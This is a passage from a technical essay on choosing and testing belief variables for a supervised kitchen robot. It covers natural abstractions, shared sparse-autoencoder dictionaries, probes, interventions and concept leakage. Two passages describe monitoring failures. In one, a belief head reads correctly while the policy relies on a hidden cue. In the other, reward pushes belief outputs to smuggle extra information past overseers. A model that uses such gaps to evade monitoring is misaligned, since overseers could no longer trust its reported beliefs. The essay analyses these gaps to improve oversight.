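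Animals, which don't learn from photographs, provide similar evidence. Erik and colleagues quote an overview by Jan Kirchner, who notes that flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at particular angles. But some mammals arrange these neurons in pinwheel patterns and others don't, so neurons with the same function can be laid out differently. Edges are also a special case, because detecting them is an efficient way to encode almost any image. Shared edge detectors are therefore only weak evidence that different learners will share a concept of a mug, and even weaker evidence that they will share a concept of "clean enough".

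Other results show that shared training doesn't guarantee agreement. Erik and colleagues cite a study of networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups. The networks learned different representations, and in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order. An early comparison of vision networks also found several features that appeared in one network but not in others.

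### The objection from physics

Some sceptics doubt that the environment has a single structure for agents to find, and their first example is a gas. Physicists define its entropy by dividing the continuous range of possible positions and speeds into cells and counting them, but they have to choose the cell size. The sceptics also question temperature, which seems more objective, because a gas of molecules and a box of radiation can have the same temperature without sharing any single microscopic property that explains it.

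The sceptics also point out that theories for different scales don't fit together neatly. For example, a theory of light rays predicts infinite brightness along the bright curve that sunlight makes inside a mug. A theory of waves corrects this, but the overall pattern is hard to describe without returning to rays. An agent that learned from molecules or galaxies might form variables that never combine easily with ours. On this view, current models agree because they all learn about the human-scale world from human instruments, and other groups of learners could agree on something else.

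Wentworth holds that the right summary of a gas is a fact about the gas and not about any mind. Natural latents give him a partial answer to sceptics. Their definition doesn't require cells, and it lets each observable determine the variable through a different function. The motion of the water in a kettle and the infrared light from its surface can each be used to calculate the temperature in a different way, so temperature's many physical forms are not a problem for the theory. But someone still has to supply the observables and their probability distribution, which involves the choices that the sceptics object to.

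The argument about scale is harder to answer, but it implies that convergence is limited, not impossible. People and kitchen robots handle the same objects at the same scale, so they could share many variables even if an agent that studied proteins did not share them.

### The criticisms of 2023

Most of the technical criticism predates the theorems that Wentworth and Lorell published in September 2025. The review by Erik and colleagues appeared on 16 March 2023, according to the forum index *Natural Abstraction*. Wentworth replied in detail and accepted most of its points about missing theory.

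One objection was that the theorems applied only in infinite limits. An early example, the Telephone Theorem, concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. As the chain gets longer, only the information it passes on perfectly survives. Erik and colleagues objected that most useful variables don't survive, such as a gear's speed, which matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy.

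The same is true of a mug that is in either the sink or the cupboard, with a 10% chance each hour that somebody moves it to the other place. The mug's current location predicts its location an hour later with 90% accuracy, and ten hours later with 55% accuracy. In the limit it predicts nothing, so the Telephone Theorem would exclude the mug's location, even though the robot needs it all morning. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed finite versions, and said later in the discussion that they had turned out harder than he expected. The 2025 theorems fill this gap because their error bounds apply over an hour as well as in the limit.

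Another criticism was that the definitions depend on how one describes the system. Suppose two mugs slide along a shelf, and their positions, in centimetres from the middle, are equally likely to be (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3) or (−3, −1). Either position determines the other, so they share two bits of information. The same mugs can be described just as completely by their midpoint and the first position minus the second. Each of these numbers is 2 or −2, and they are independent, so this description contains no redundant information.

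Wentworth replied that there is a preferred way to divide up the world, because influences are local and an agent's sensors don't normally mix distant places together. Erik Jenner wasn't convinced, since physicists often describe particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. Wentworth's reply seems good enough as a starting point for a robot with two cameras, because the cameras are physically separate. But Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two learners agree on the observables, so their theorems don't settle the general question.

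A third problem was that the theorems didn't address the size of the summaries. Wentworth had claimed it was "basically proven" that information relevant far away fits into a small summary, but he conceded that he had overstated the result when Erik and colleagues pointed this out. A related theorem, which generalises one by Koopman, Pitman and Darmois, showed that if a system has a small enough summary, most of its probability distribution takes a simple form. But it assumed that the summary existed, which was what needed explaining, and Wentworth accepted that this was a large gap. He also told the reviewers that his proof connecting the theorem to redundancy was wrong, and that he thought the result itself had an 80% chance of being false.

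The table compares the main criticisms with the 2025 theorems.

| Criticism | Wentworth's reply | Do the 2025 theorems answer it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The results hold only in infinite limits | Agreed | Yes, with explicit error bounds |
| Many proofs are only sketches | He was waiting for the right definitions before formalising | Yes, for the central claims |
| The results depend on the choice of variables | Locality supplies a preferred choice | No, they assume agreement on the observables |
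| They ignore how learners encode information | Agreed, and working on it | No, they measure only how much information is missing |
| They don't separate individual concepts | Broadly agreed | No, they treat the whole shared variable at once |
| They don't show that summaries are small | Agreed | No, a natural latent can contain a million bits |
| They don't show that training selects these variables | Broadly agreed | No, the paper gives only an intuitive argument |

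The theorems therefore give the mathematics a much firmer basis, but they do little to explain why trained agents agree. Experiments are still needed to determine whether kitchens contain useful natural latents and whether training leads robots to represent them.

### What a shared representation is about

Agreement between models doesn't settle what they represent. The earlier example of a robot feature that responds to both mugs and poorly lit bowls shows one reason why. *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a July 2026 conference paper, gives another. When someone sees a dog, the dog causes a pattern of light, which causes an image on the retina, which causes activity in the brain. The brain activity correlates with every step in the chain, so correlation can't show which step it represents.

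On one family of theories, a state represents a dog if the system has the function of responding to dogs. In classical versions, such functions come from evolution, so artificial networks seem unable to represent anything. These versions also exclude Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a person created by a chance lightning strike. *The Concept of Representation in ML* favours the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that a system can acquire such functions by learning from success and failure. What a state represents then depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it.

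A robot's training can supply this kind of history. If the robot lost reward whenever it brought tea in a bowl, training gave the feature the function of finding mugs. If the training kitchen had no bowls, training didn't settle whether the feature's function was to find mugs or anything mug-shaped. The designer can ignore this ambiguity in that kitchen, because both readings lead to the same behaviour, but it may matter once the robot moves to a kitchen with bowls.

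### When shared data is enough

A designer who supervises beliefs needs agreement among similar agents, not among all possible minds. If ten robots train in the same kitchen with the same cameras, and all of them represent which shelf the mug is on, the shelf is a promising target for an eleventh. This is true even if the sceptics are right that the agreement comes from the recordings or the network design rather than the kitchen, because the eleventh robot has all three.

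The designer has to measure this agreement before adding the belief loss. Robots that all learn to predict the mug's shelf from labels will agree about it, so their agreement is no evidence that they would have tracked it without the labels.

The cause of convergence matters when the data change. Suppose a large blue tea tin stands on the same shelf as the mug in every training recording. All ten robots might learn to look for the tin, because it is easier to see than the mug. Their internal states would agree, and a belief head for the mug's shelf would make no mistakes. The redundancy errors would also be zero, because either camera can find the tin. In a house without the tin, all ten robots could fail together. Training another ten on the same recordings wouldn't reveal the problem. Moving the tin in some of the recordings would, but the designer can only break correlations like this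 one if somebody has noticed them.

A designer who replaces the sensors should expect to revise the list of targets, even if the environment explains all the agreement. A mug of hot tea shows up clearly on a heat-sensing camera, but an empty mug at room temperature barely stands out from the shelf. The empty mug's location may therefore be redundant across two ordinary cameras but not across an ordinary camera and a heat-sensing one. A mug's warmth is more likely to be redundant across two heat-sensing cameras than across either of those pairs.

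### Concepts that people lack

A more capable agent may rely on variables that its designer has never thought of. The natural abstraction hypothesis allows for this. Erik and colleagues' version includes the claim that general-purpose minds can learn one another's natural abstractions, much as someone who has never seen snow can learn the concept from a few examples. They make an exception for concepts too complex for a human brain. For instance, much of an oak's DNA is the same in every other oak. This redundancy makes the shared sequence a good candidate for a natural abstraction, but it is far too long for anyone to keep in mind.

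AlphaZero also gives designers a reason to be cautious about lists of human concepts. A search for human chess concepts in AlphaZero can find them but can't rule out others. AlphaZero plays better than any person, partly because it examines so many positions and perhaps partly because it uses patterns that no chess book describes. Belief heads for material, king safety and other familiar ideas could be perfectly accurate and still miss those patterns.

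The same could happen in a kitchen. A robot with a microphone might learn that a certain mixture of sounds from upstairs means someone will soon come down and move the mug. People have no word for that mixture, so it wouldn't be on the designer's list. The belief heads for the mug, the kettle and cleanliness could all work while the robot's decisions depended on something else.

A designer can estimate how much the list leaves out without knowing what is missing. Let $h$ be the robot's hidden state, $B$ the outputs of its belief heads, and $F$ some future event. Because the heads compute $B$ from $h$,

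$$I(h;F \mid B) = H(F \mid B) - H(F \mid h)$$

This is the number of bits that the hidden state reveals about the event beyond what the listed beliefs reveal. Suppose the listed beliefs always imply a 50% chance that someone will move the mug in the next hour, while the full hidden state implies either 90% or 10%. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the list leaves out about half a bit of the state's information about this event. The robot might not use that information, and the designer can't tell from the figure which sounds, if any, carry it.

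## From a candidate variable to a tested training target

To supervise a belief that an agent would have formed anyway, a designer has to find a candidate variable, get labels for it, and check that agents use it without being trained on those labels. Researchers have done most of these steps, usually on language or vision models, but no published work appears to combine them for an agent that acts.

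| Step | Published so far | Still only proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate mediation and redundancy from data | Tests on Gaussian variables and pairs of images | Screening a robot's recordings for belief variables |
| Extract features that trained models share | A shared dictionary for three vision models | A shared dictionary for several agents |
| Name the features | Automatic names for features of image models | Definitions precise enough to produce labels |
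| Take labels from a second part of the world | Prediction of a noisy extra signal in toy tasks | Labels for a variable chosen for its redundancy |
| Decode the variable from agents without belief supervision | Probes on toy tasks | Probes for a variable derived from the environment |
| Intervene on the variable | Tests on language models | Tests on a robot's candidate beliefs |
| Supervise the variable and compare it with a handwritten target | Nothing | The whole comparison |

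### Estimating redundancy and mediation from recordings

Redundancy is fairly easy to estimate once somebody has proposed a variable. The designer labels some recordings by hand with the mug's shelf, then trains one classifier to predict the shelf from the left camera and another to predict it from the right. On recordings that a classifier $q$ hasn't seen, its average log loss satisfies, apart from sampling error,

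$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log_2 q(\Lambda' \mid X_i) \;\ge\; H(\Lambda' \mid X_i)$$

because no predictor can beat the true probabilities. A low loss therefore establishes redundancy, while a high loss may only mean that the classifier is poor. The unseen recordings should come from different days, since neighbouring video frames are nearly identical.

The estimated number of bits depends on the method. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026), a paper about robot policies that form an internal plan, estimates a redundancy score with a simple probe, a tuned and calibrated probe, and a nearest-neighbour method. The three methods gave different values but ranked the paper's sets of demonstrations in the same order. If this holds more widely, a designer can rank candidates with some confidence. The designer should still be careful about using the estimates in the error bound, which depends on the actual number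 of bits.

Mediation is much harder to estimate because it involves everything the two cameras record. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* that the number of samples needed to reconstruct a probability distribution grows exponentially with its dimension. The theorem requires the agent's hidden state to mediate, so its guarantee remains hard to check.

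Kleinman and colleagues also offer a way to search for a shared variable when nobody has proposed one. Their network has an encoder for each view, and each encoder divides its output into a shared part $z_c$ and a private part. The training loss has terms for four things:

- how badly the network reconstructs both views,
- how much the two encoders disagree about $z_c$,
- how much information the shared part stores, and
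- how much the private parts store, at a higher price per bit.

The difference in penalties pushes the network to encode anything visible in both views in the shared part. When the two views of a computer-generated scene differed in the colours of the floor, wall and object, the network encoded those colours in the private parts and the remaining factors in the shared part.

Their definition allows each view to give a probability distribution over $z_c$, not just a single value, but the two distributions must match whenever the views occur together. Like the exact definition, it finds no shared variable when the sensors are noisy enough that every combination of readings is possible. But training only penalises mismatches, so the method can still find nearly shared variables, and the size of the penalty determines how nearly shared they must be. Kleinman and colleagues prove that an ideal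 version of the method separates shared from private information, but they warn that it may not separate the shared factors from one another. A colour, for example, can be described equally well by its red, green and blue levels or by its hue, saturation and brightness. In a kitchen, the method could return a single representation that mixes the mug, the kettle and the lighting.

The resampling method described earlier is more useful for ruling candidates out. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* reports one numerical check, on 24 noisy measurements of a hidden number. The noise had half the standard deviation of the number. The hidden number mediates exactly, but one measurement gives 2.14 bits less information about it than all 24 do, which is its redundancy error. Using only the distribution of the measurements, the method produced a latent with a redundancy error of 2.13 bits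 and a mediation error of 0.001 bits. The post's theorem implies that any exact mediator of these measurements has a redundancy error of at least 2.13/7, or about 0.3 bits. Grouping the measurements into two batches of 12 would reduce the hidden number's redundancy error to 0.49 bits, but the theorem would not apply because it requires at least three observables.

A reply under the post says that ruling out better latents is rarely necessary. More typically, one would find some internal signal by any method and then check whether it satisfies the two conditions.

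### Dictionaries that several models share

One source of internal signals is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which describes a network's activations $a$ as a combination of a few features from a long list:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W(a-b)\big), \qquad \hat{a} = Dz$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature, and the set of these directions is called a dictionary. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ so that $\hat{a}$ is close to $a$.

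Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary for three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained to classify images. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all three used the same list of 6,144 features. At each training step, the method picked a model $i$ at random, computed the features $z_i$ from its activations, and tried to reconstruct the activations of every model from them:

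$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j}\lVert A_j - D_j z_i\rVert$$

More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models, but not necessarily on the same parts of the same images, so the team also measured how often a feature that was active in one model was active in the other two. Overall, this was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP. For roughly the 100 features that contribute most to reconstruction, it was 50–80%. Among features that were often active in all three models at once, how often they were active together was strongly correlated with how much they contributed to reconstruction ($r = 0.89$).

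These results are promising for a designer who wants a list of shared variables, but the training objective favours features that help to reconstruct every model. The team therefore compared the shared dictionary with dictionaries trained on each model separately. Only 38% of the shared features had a reasonably close match in the ViT's own dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training discovers concepts that separate training misses. Joint training might also create features to suit its objective, and these experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

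Keeping only shared features could also remove information a robot needs for tasks such as reaching for a mug. Some features were active only in DINOv2, including several for depth, converging lines and the tilt of a scene.

### Same data, different features

The low overlap is less surprising given how much SAEs vary even when trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They matched the features one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Two SAEs for a small language model shared 42% of their features, and two much larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for the small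 model, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a feature's interpretability is not evidence that another run would find it.

Later work found more stability in some respects and less in others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) varied the amount of data. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026) varied the dictionary size and the kind of text. The studies use different matching rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

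| What differed between the SAEs | Model | Features with a match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random seed (Paulo and Belrose) | Pythia 160M | 42% |
| Random seed (Paulo and Belrose) | Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| Random seed (Gerasimov and colleagues) | GPT-2 | About 75% on average |
| 50 million against 500 million tokens (Ghosh and colleagues) | Gemma-2-2B | 29% |
| 4,000 features against five larger sizes (Peng and colleagues) | Two text-embedding models | About 70% matched in all five |
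| Kind of training text (Peng and colleagues) | Two text-embedding models | 26–59% |

Frequent features tend to be stable. In GPT-2, stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%. The unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and the like, and removing four times as many of them did less damage than removing stable features. A theory by Peng and colleagues predicts this pattern. If a model's representations are sparse combinations of basic features, then larger SAEs should recover more of those features, starting with the most common. The theory requires every pair of features to sometimes occur separately. A mug that always stands next to the same tea tin violates this condition, so an SAE might find one feature for both.

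Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, taken together, occupy largely the same region of the activation space in every run. The runs differ in how they divide that region into individual directions. In a robot, one SAE might find separate features for the mug and the kettle, while another finds two mixtures of them. A designer could still conclude that both pairs of features span the same two-dimensional space, but wouldn't know which directions in it to label.

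Two features can match even when one is a mixture of the other and something else. An equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each of them, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. Two unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions would almost never be this similar by chance, so a match is strong evidence that two features are related, but not that they are the same variable.

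A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when its features are not yet stable. In the Gemma-2-2B experiments, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million, but only 2% of their features had a strict match. This matters for robots, which usually produce far less data than the internet does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends reporting how stable the features are across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss. A designer should do the same, and keep only features that recur both across SAEs for one robot and across separately trained robots.

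### Discovering concepts first and naming them later

A stable feature is only a direction in a network. The designer needs a definition that other people can apply, so somebody has to work out what the feature refers to. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell argue that natural latents guarantee that two agents' terms can in principle be translated, but that the agents still have to do "the hard work" of figuring out which words refer to which variables.

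*Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains SAEs on three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and then names the features automatically. The names range from simple ("maroon") to complex ("conversation"). Across four image collections, the pictures that most strongly activated a feature usually fitted its name but otherwise looked quite different from one another. This evidence is a set of examples, so it doesn't give an error rate. "Conversation" is also too vague to use as a label for a belief head, because two people might disagree about whether a glance across the kitchen counts.

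Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, used a more controlled method. They trained a classifier to decide whether a phrase was a named entity, such as a person, place or date, without telling it which kind. The classifier had 32 internal classes:

$$P(\text{entity} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{i=1}^{32} e^{W_i x}\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the language model's representation of the phrase, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. The classifier could use its classes in any way, but the team added two penalties that encouraged it to use many classes overall and only one for each phrase. They then scored how well the classes matched human categories, from 0 to 1. The classes derived from a model called ELMo matched the category of people well (0.81), and those from BERT matched dates fairly well (0.70). Neither set distinguished laws, languages or events, which all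 scored 0.03 or lower. Both sets separated numbers up to about seven from larger ones, whereas the human categories separate numbers like "three" from numbers like "third".

Such agreement is stronger evidence than an accurate probe, because nobody gave the classifier the categories. Michael and colleagues add that the test can miss real structure. A designer could adapt the test by training a classifier on a robot's hidden state to decide whether there is a mug in the kitchen, then checking whether the classifier's internal classes correspond to shelves, colours or something unexpected.

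### Labels from a second part of the world

A designer can read a redundant variable from one part of the world and use it as a label for a belief head that receives input only from another part. For example, the robot's belief head might receive only the left camera's images and learn to predict what the right camera shows. Kleinman and colleagues make the related observation that animals can learn about objects by connecting what they see with what they hear.

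This arrangement also teaches the head to be uncertain when it should be. If the mug is sometimes hidden from the left camera, the head minimises its loss by giving the true probability of each location, given what it has seen. Suppose the mug is in the sink or the cupboard, and the right camera's labels are wrong 10% of the time for reasons unconnected with the left camera. If the correct belief in "sink" is $p$, the head learns

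$$q = 0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$$

It will never be more than 90% confident, but a designer who knows the error rate can recover the correct belief as $p = (q-0.1)/0.8$.

The correction fails if the two cameras make the same mistakes. Suppose sunlight reflecting off a wet worktop sometimes makes a mug in the sink appear to both cameras to be in the cupboard. Two cameras that are each correct 90% of the time agree 82% of the time if their errors are independent, but always agree if their errors always coincide, so the cameras with the shared fault look more reliable. The head learns to report the cupboard confidently whenever the reflection appears, and further labels from the right-hand camera will agree with it. A method that searches for shared variables would make the same mistake, because the mug's apparent location is more redundant across the two views than its actual location.

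More footage from the same cameras can't reveal this. The designer needs a source whose faults have different causes, such as scales under the shelves, or a person who opens the cupboard to check at a sample of moments. If 100 independently chosen checks find no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%. The checks should ideally include plenty of sunny mornings.

Later footage can also serve as labels, but this creates a selection problem. Suppose the mug is in a closed cupboard half the time. People open the cupboard 80% of the time when the mug is there and 20% of the time when it isn't, because they usually remember where they left it. If the designer labels only the moments when someone opens the door, the mug will be in the cupboard in 80% of the labelled examples. The head will then overestimate how often the mug is there, even though every label is correct. Opening the door at random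 times would avoid this.

### Finding the variable in agents that were never taught it

Before adding a belief loss, the designer should train several robots without one and look for the variable in their hidden states, for example with a probe. High probe accuracy is weak evidence without controls. Michael and colleagues warn that supervised probes can find weak patterns in a large set of features, which makes the model appear to have structure that it doesn't.

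The designer could compare the probe's accuracy on the mug's location with its accuracy on an untrained copy of the network, and with its accuracy on a control variable. A good control would be the location of a fruit bowl that is as visible as the mug and moves as often, but is irrelevant to every errand. If the probe finds the bowl just as easily, the robot's network may be passing on everything in the image. Testing while the mug is out of sight also helps, because its location can then come only from the robot's memory.

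*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) gives an example of such a comparison. Its method extracts high-level variables from a network without requiring a proposed list, and was tested on a network that had learned a divisibility task. One discovered variable had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept from the task. Two other concepts had agreement scores of 0.55 and 0.32, while the negative controls scored at most 0.14. The paper notes that low agreement is hard to interpret, because the network may have solved the problem in another way, perhaps with a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. It leaves to future work steering experiments, which would change the discovered variables and measure the effect.

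For the robot, the designer can perform such an experiment by choosing two moments, A and B, that are alike except for which of two shelves the mug is on. Let $w$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The designer then replaces the hidden state at A with

$$h' = h_A + \big[w\cdot(h_B-h_A)\big]\,w$$

The intervention copies the mug's coordinate from B into the hidden state at A and leaves the rest of that state unchanged. If the policy uses that coordinate, the robot at A should reach for the shelf that holds the mug at B, and its other behaviour should not change. Shifting the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction should not make the robot reach for that shelf.

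Success would show that the coordinate can control the robot, but the robot might not normally use it. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) explains that a network's internal state is so flexible that changing its activations can control its behaviour through directions it doesn't ordinarily use. The paper therefore tests separately whether a compact internal state is sufficient, whether it gives selective control, and whether the unmodified model relies on it. To test whether the robot normally relies on the mug's coordinate, the designer could remove it during a normal errand and see whether the robot starts looking in the wrong place.

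A negative result is also ambiguous, partly because of redundancy. The designer chose the variable because it can be read from several parts of the world, so the robot may hold several copies of it. If the robot still has a copy from the current image, removing the one in its memory may change nothing. Across five mixtures of demonstrations, *Reasoning as a Distribution* found that lower redundancy always went with stronger steering. This is consistent with the worry, although the paper's redundancy score may not match Wentworth and Lorell's definition. The designer can separate the copies by repeating the intervention while the mug is out of sight.

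### Why a supervised agent can't be its own evidence

The belief loss makes the variable readable whether or not the policy needs it, so probing the robot after adding the loss can't show that the policy uses the variable, even though this order would be quicker. Suppose the policy finds the mug by looking for the tea tin, as in the earlier example. Part of the hidden state, $u$, records where the tin is, and the policy reads $u$. The belief loss then trains another part, $v$, to record where the mug is, and the belief head reads $v$. Both the head and a separate probe find the mug with perfect accuracy. When somebody moves only the tin, the head still gives the right shelf, but the robot reaches for the wrong one. Anyone monitoring the head would think the robot knew where the mug was and ignored that information.

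If the policy does not use the variable $v$ that the head reads, changing $v$ will not change where the robot reaches, so it is worth repeating the intervention after supervision. Even if the robot's reach does change, the robot may rely on $v$ only because the belief loss made it available. Testing whether robots would have formed the variable anyway requires robots trained without that loss.

A robot with a canonical target might do better than one without a belief loss just because its training signal is denser, as in the touch tasks of Nguyen and colleagues. For the final comparison, the designer should therefore also train robots to predict a handwritten variable that is equally easy to learn, and test all three groups in a kitchen they haven't seen. If the canonical target does no better than the handwritten one, there was little point in looking for it.

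### Extra information in the belief outputs

Some designs go further and give the policy only the outputs of the belief heads. This design, called a concept bottleneck, is appealing because the listed beliefs should then account for everything the robot does. In practice, the outputs can carry more information than their names suggest, which is known as concept leakage.

Suppose the correct probability that the mug is in the sink is 92.5%, whether the kettle is hot or cold. Information about the kettle would help the policy, but the list has no head for it. During training, reward can push the mug head to output 95% when the kettle is hot and 90% when it is cold. If the two cases are equally common, this increases the mug head's loss by only about 0.007 bits on average, but it gives the policy a full bit of information about the kettle. The head's best guess is "sink" in both cases, so its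 accuracy doesn't change.

Some variation in confidence is legitimate, because a robot should be less sure of the mug's location in the dark. A designer who can calculate the correct belief $b^*$ in a test kitchen can measure the leakage about another fact $Z$ as

$$I(B; Z \mid b^*)$$

where $B$ is the head's output. Darkness lowers $b^*$ itself, so a head that reports $b^*$ exactly has no leakage by this measure, while the code for the kettle counts as one bit.

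The designer can train the belief heads only on the belief loss, not on reward. This removes the incentive to invent a code, but small errors in a head's output may still depend on the kettle, and the policy can learn to exploit them. Replacing each output with its most likely value would remove most of the leak, but it would also erase the difference between 55% and 95% confidence, which is a large part of the reason for supervising beliefs. Adding a head for the kettle would be better here, since the leak shows that the information is useful to the policy.

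The system that Nguyen and colleagues built avoids this problem because its policy doesn't read the head's output, but that also means the policy need not use the beliefs.

### The kitchen robot's three candidates

Suppose the designer records a month of activity in a test kitchen and trains ten robots to make tea and fetch mugs, with no belief loss. Before looking at any results, the designer decides that a candidate must meet the following standards:

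- Each of the two parts of the world leaves at most 10% of the variable's entropy unexplained.
- There is a source of labels that everyone who uses the robot would accept.
- A probe beats its control by at least 10 percentage points.
- Changing the variable inside the robot changes its behaviour as predicted in at least 80% of trials.

All the numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the procedure.

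| Step | Water above 80 °C | Mug's shelf (one of four) | Mug clean enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two parts of the world | Sound of the kettle, heat-sensing camera | Left camera, right camera | Left camera, right camera |
| Entropy left by the worse part | 8% | 5% | 65% |
| Source of labels | Thermometer | Right camera, checked by hand | Two residents, who disagree about 30 mugs in 100 |
| Probe accuracy (control) | 82% (81%) | 94% (41%) | Not tested |
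| Behaviour changes as predicted (random direction) | Not tested | 86% (4%) | Not tested |
| Result | Fails at decoding | Passes | Fails at redundancy and labelling |

The water temperature passes the early steps easily, but a probe on the robots' hidden states predicts it hardly any better than a control that uses only whether the kettle has clicked off. The robots wait for the click and don't track the temperature, so the designer should either drop this candidate or change the tasks. Green tea is usually made with water at about 80 °C, well before most kettles click off, so a robot that has to make it would have a reason to track the temperature. The designer would then have to train new robots and repeat the test.

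The mug's shelf passes every step, with the fruit bowl's location as the control for the probe and both tests run while the objects are out of sight. But the robots may be tracking the tea tin instead. To check, the designer records some errands with the tin on a different shelf from the mug and runs the same probe again. If its accuracy stays near 94%, the mug's shelf is ready for the final comparison with a handwritten target. If it falls to around 25%, which is chance for four shelves, the probe was probably reading the tin's location and the candidate fails at decoding.

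"Clean enough" fails at the start because one camera often can't see the tea ring. Close-up photographs would fix this, but not the disagreement between the residents. Suppose one resident accepts 80 of 100 mugs and the other accepts only 50 of those 80. Any single set of labels will be wrong for one resident or the other on each of the remaining 30. To avoid this, the designer might hire two outside raters and give them the same instruction sheet. The raters might agree on 97 of 100 mugs, but only because they share the sheet's standard, much as the two cameras shared a reflection. The belief head would learn that standard, which may match neither resident's.

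A more promising approach is to replace the candidate with two others, the size of the tea ring and the largest ring that each resident will accept. Two close-up photographs can both show the ring, and measuring it with a ruler can provide the labels. A resident's limit has to be inferred from their behaviour over many mornings. Both new candidates would go back to the first step. They could still fail at decoding, because robots that have only made tea and fetched mugs for nobody in particular have not needed to learn either one.
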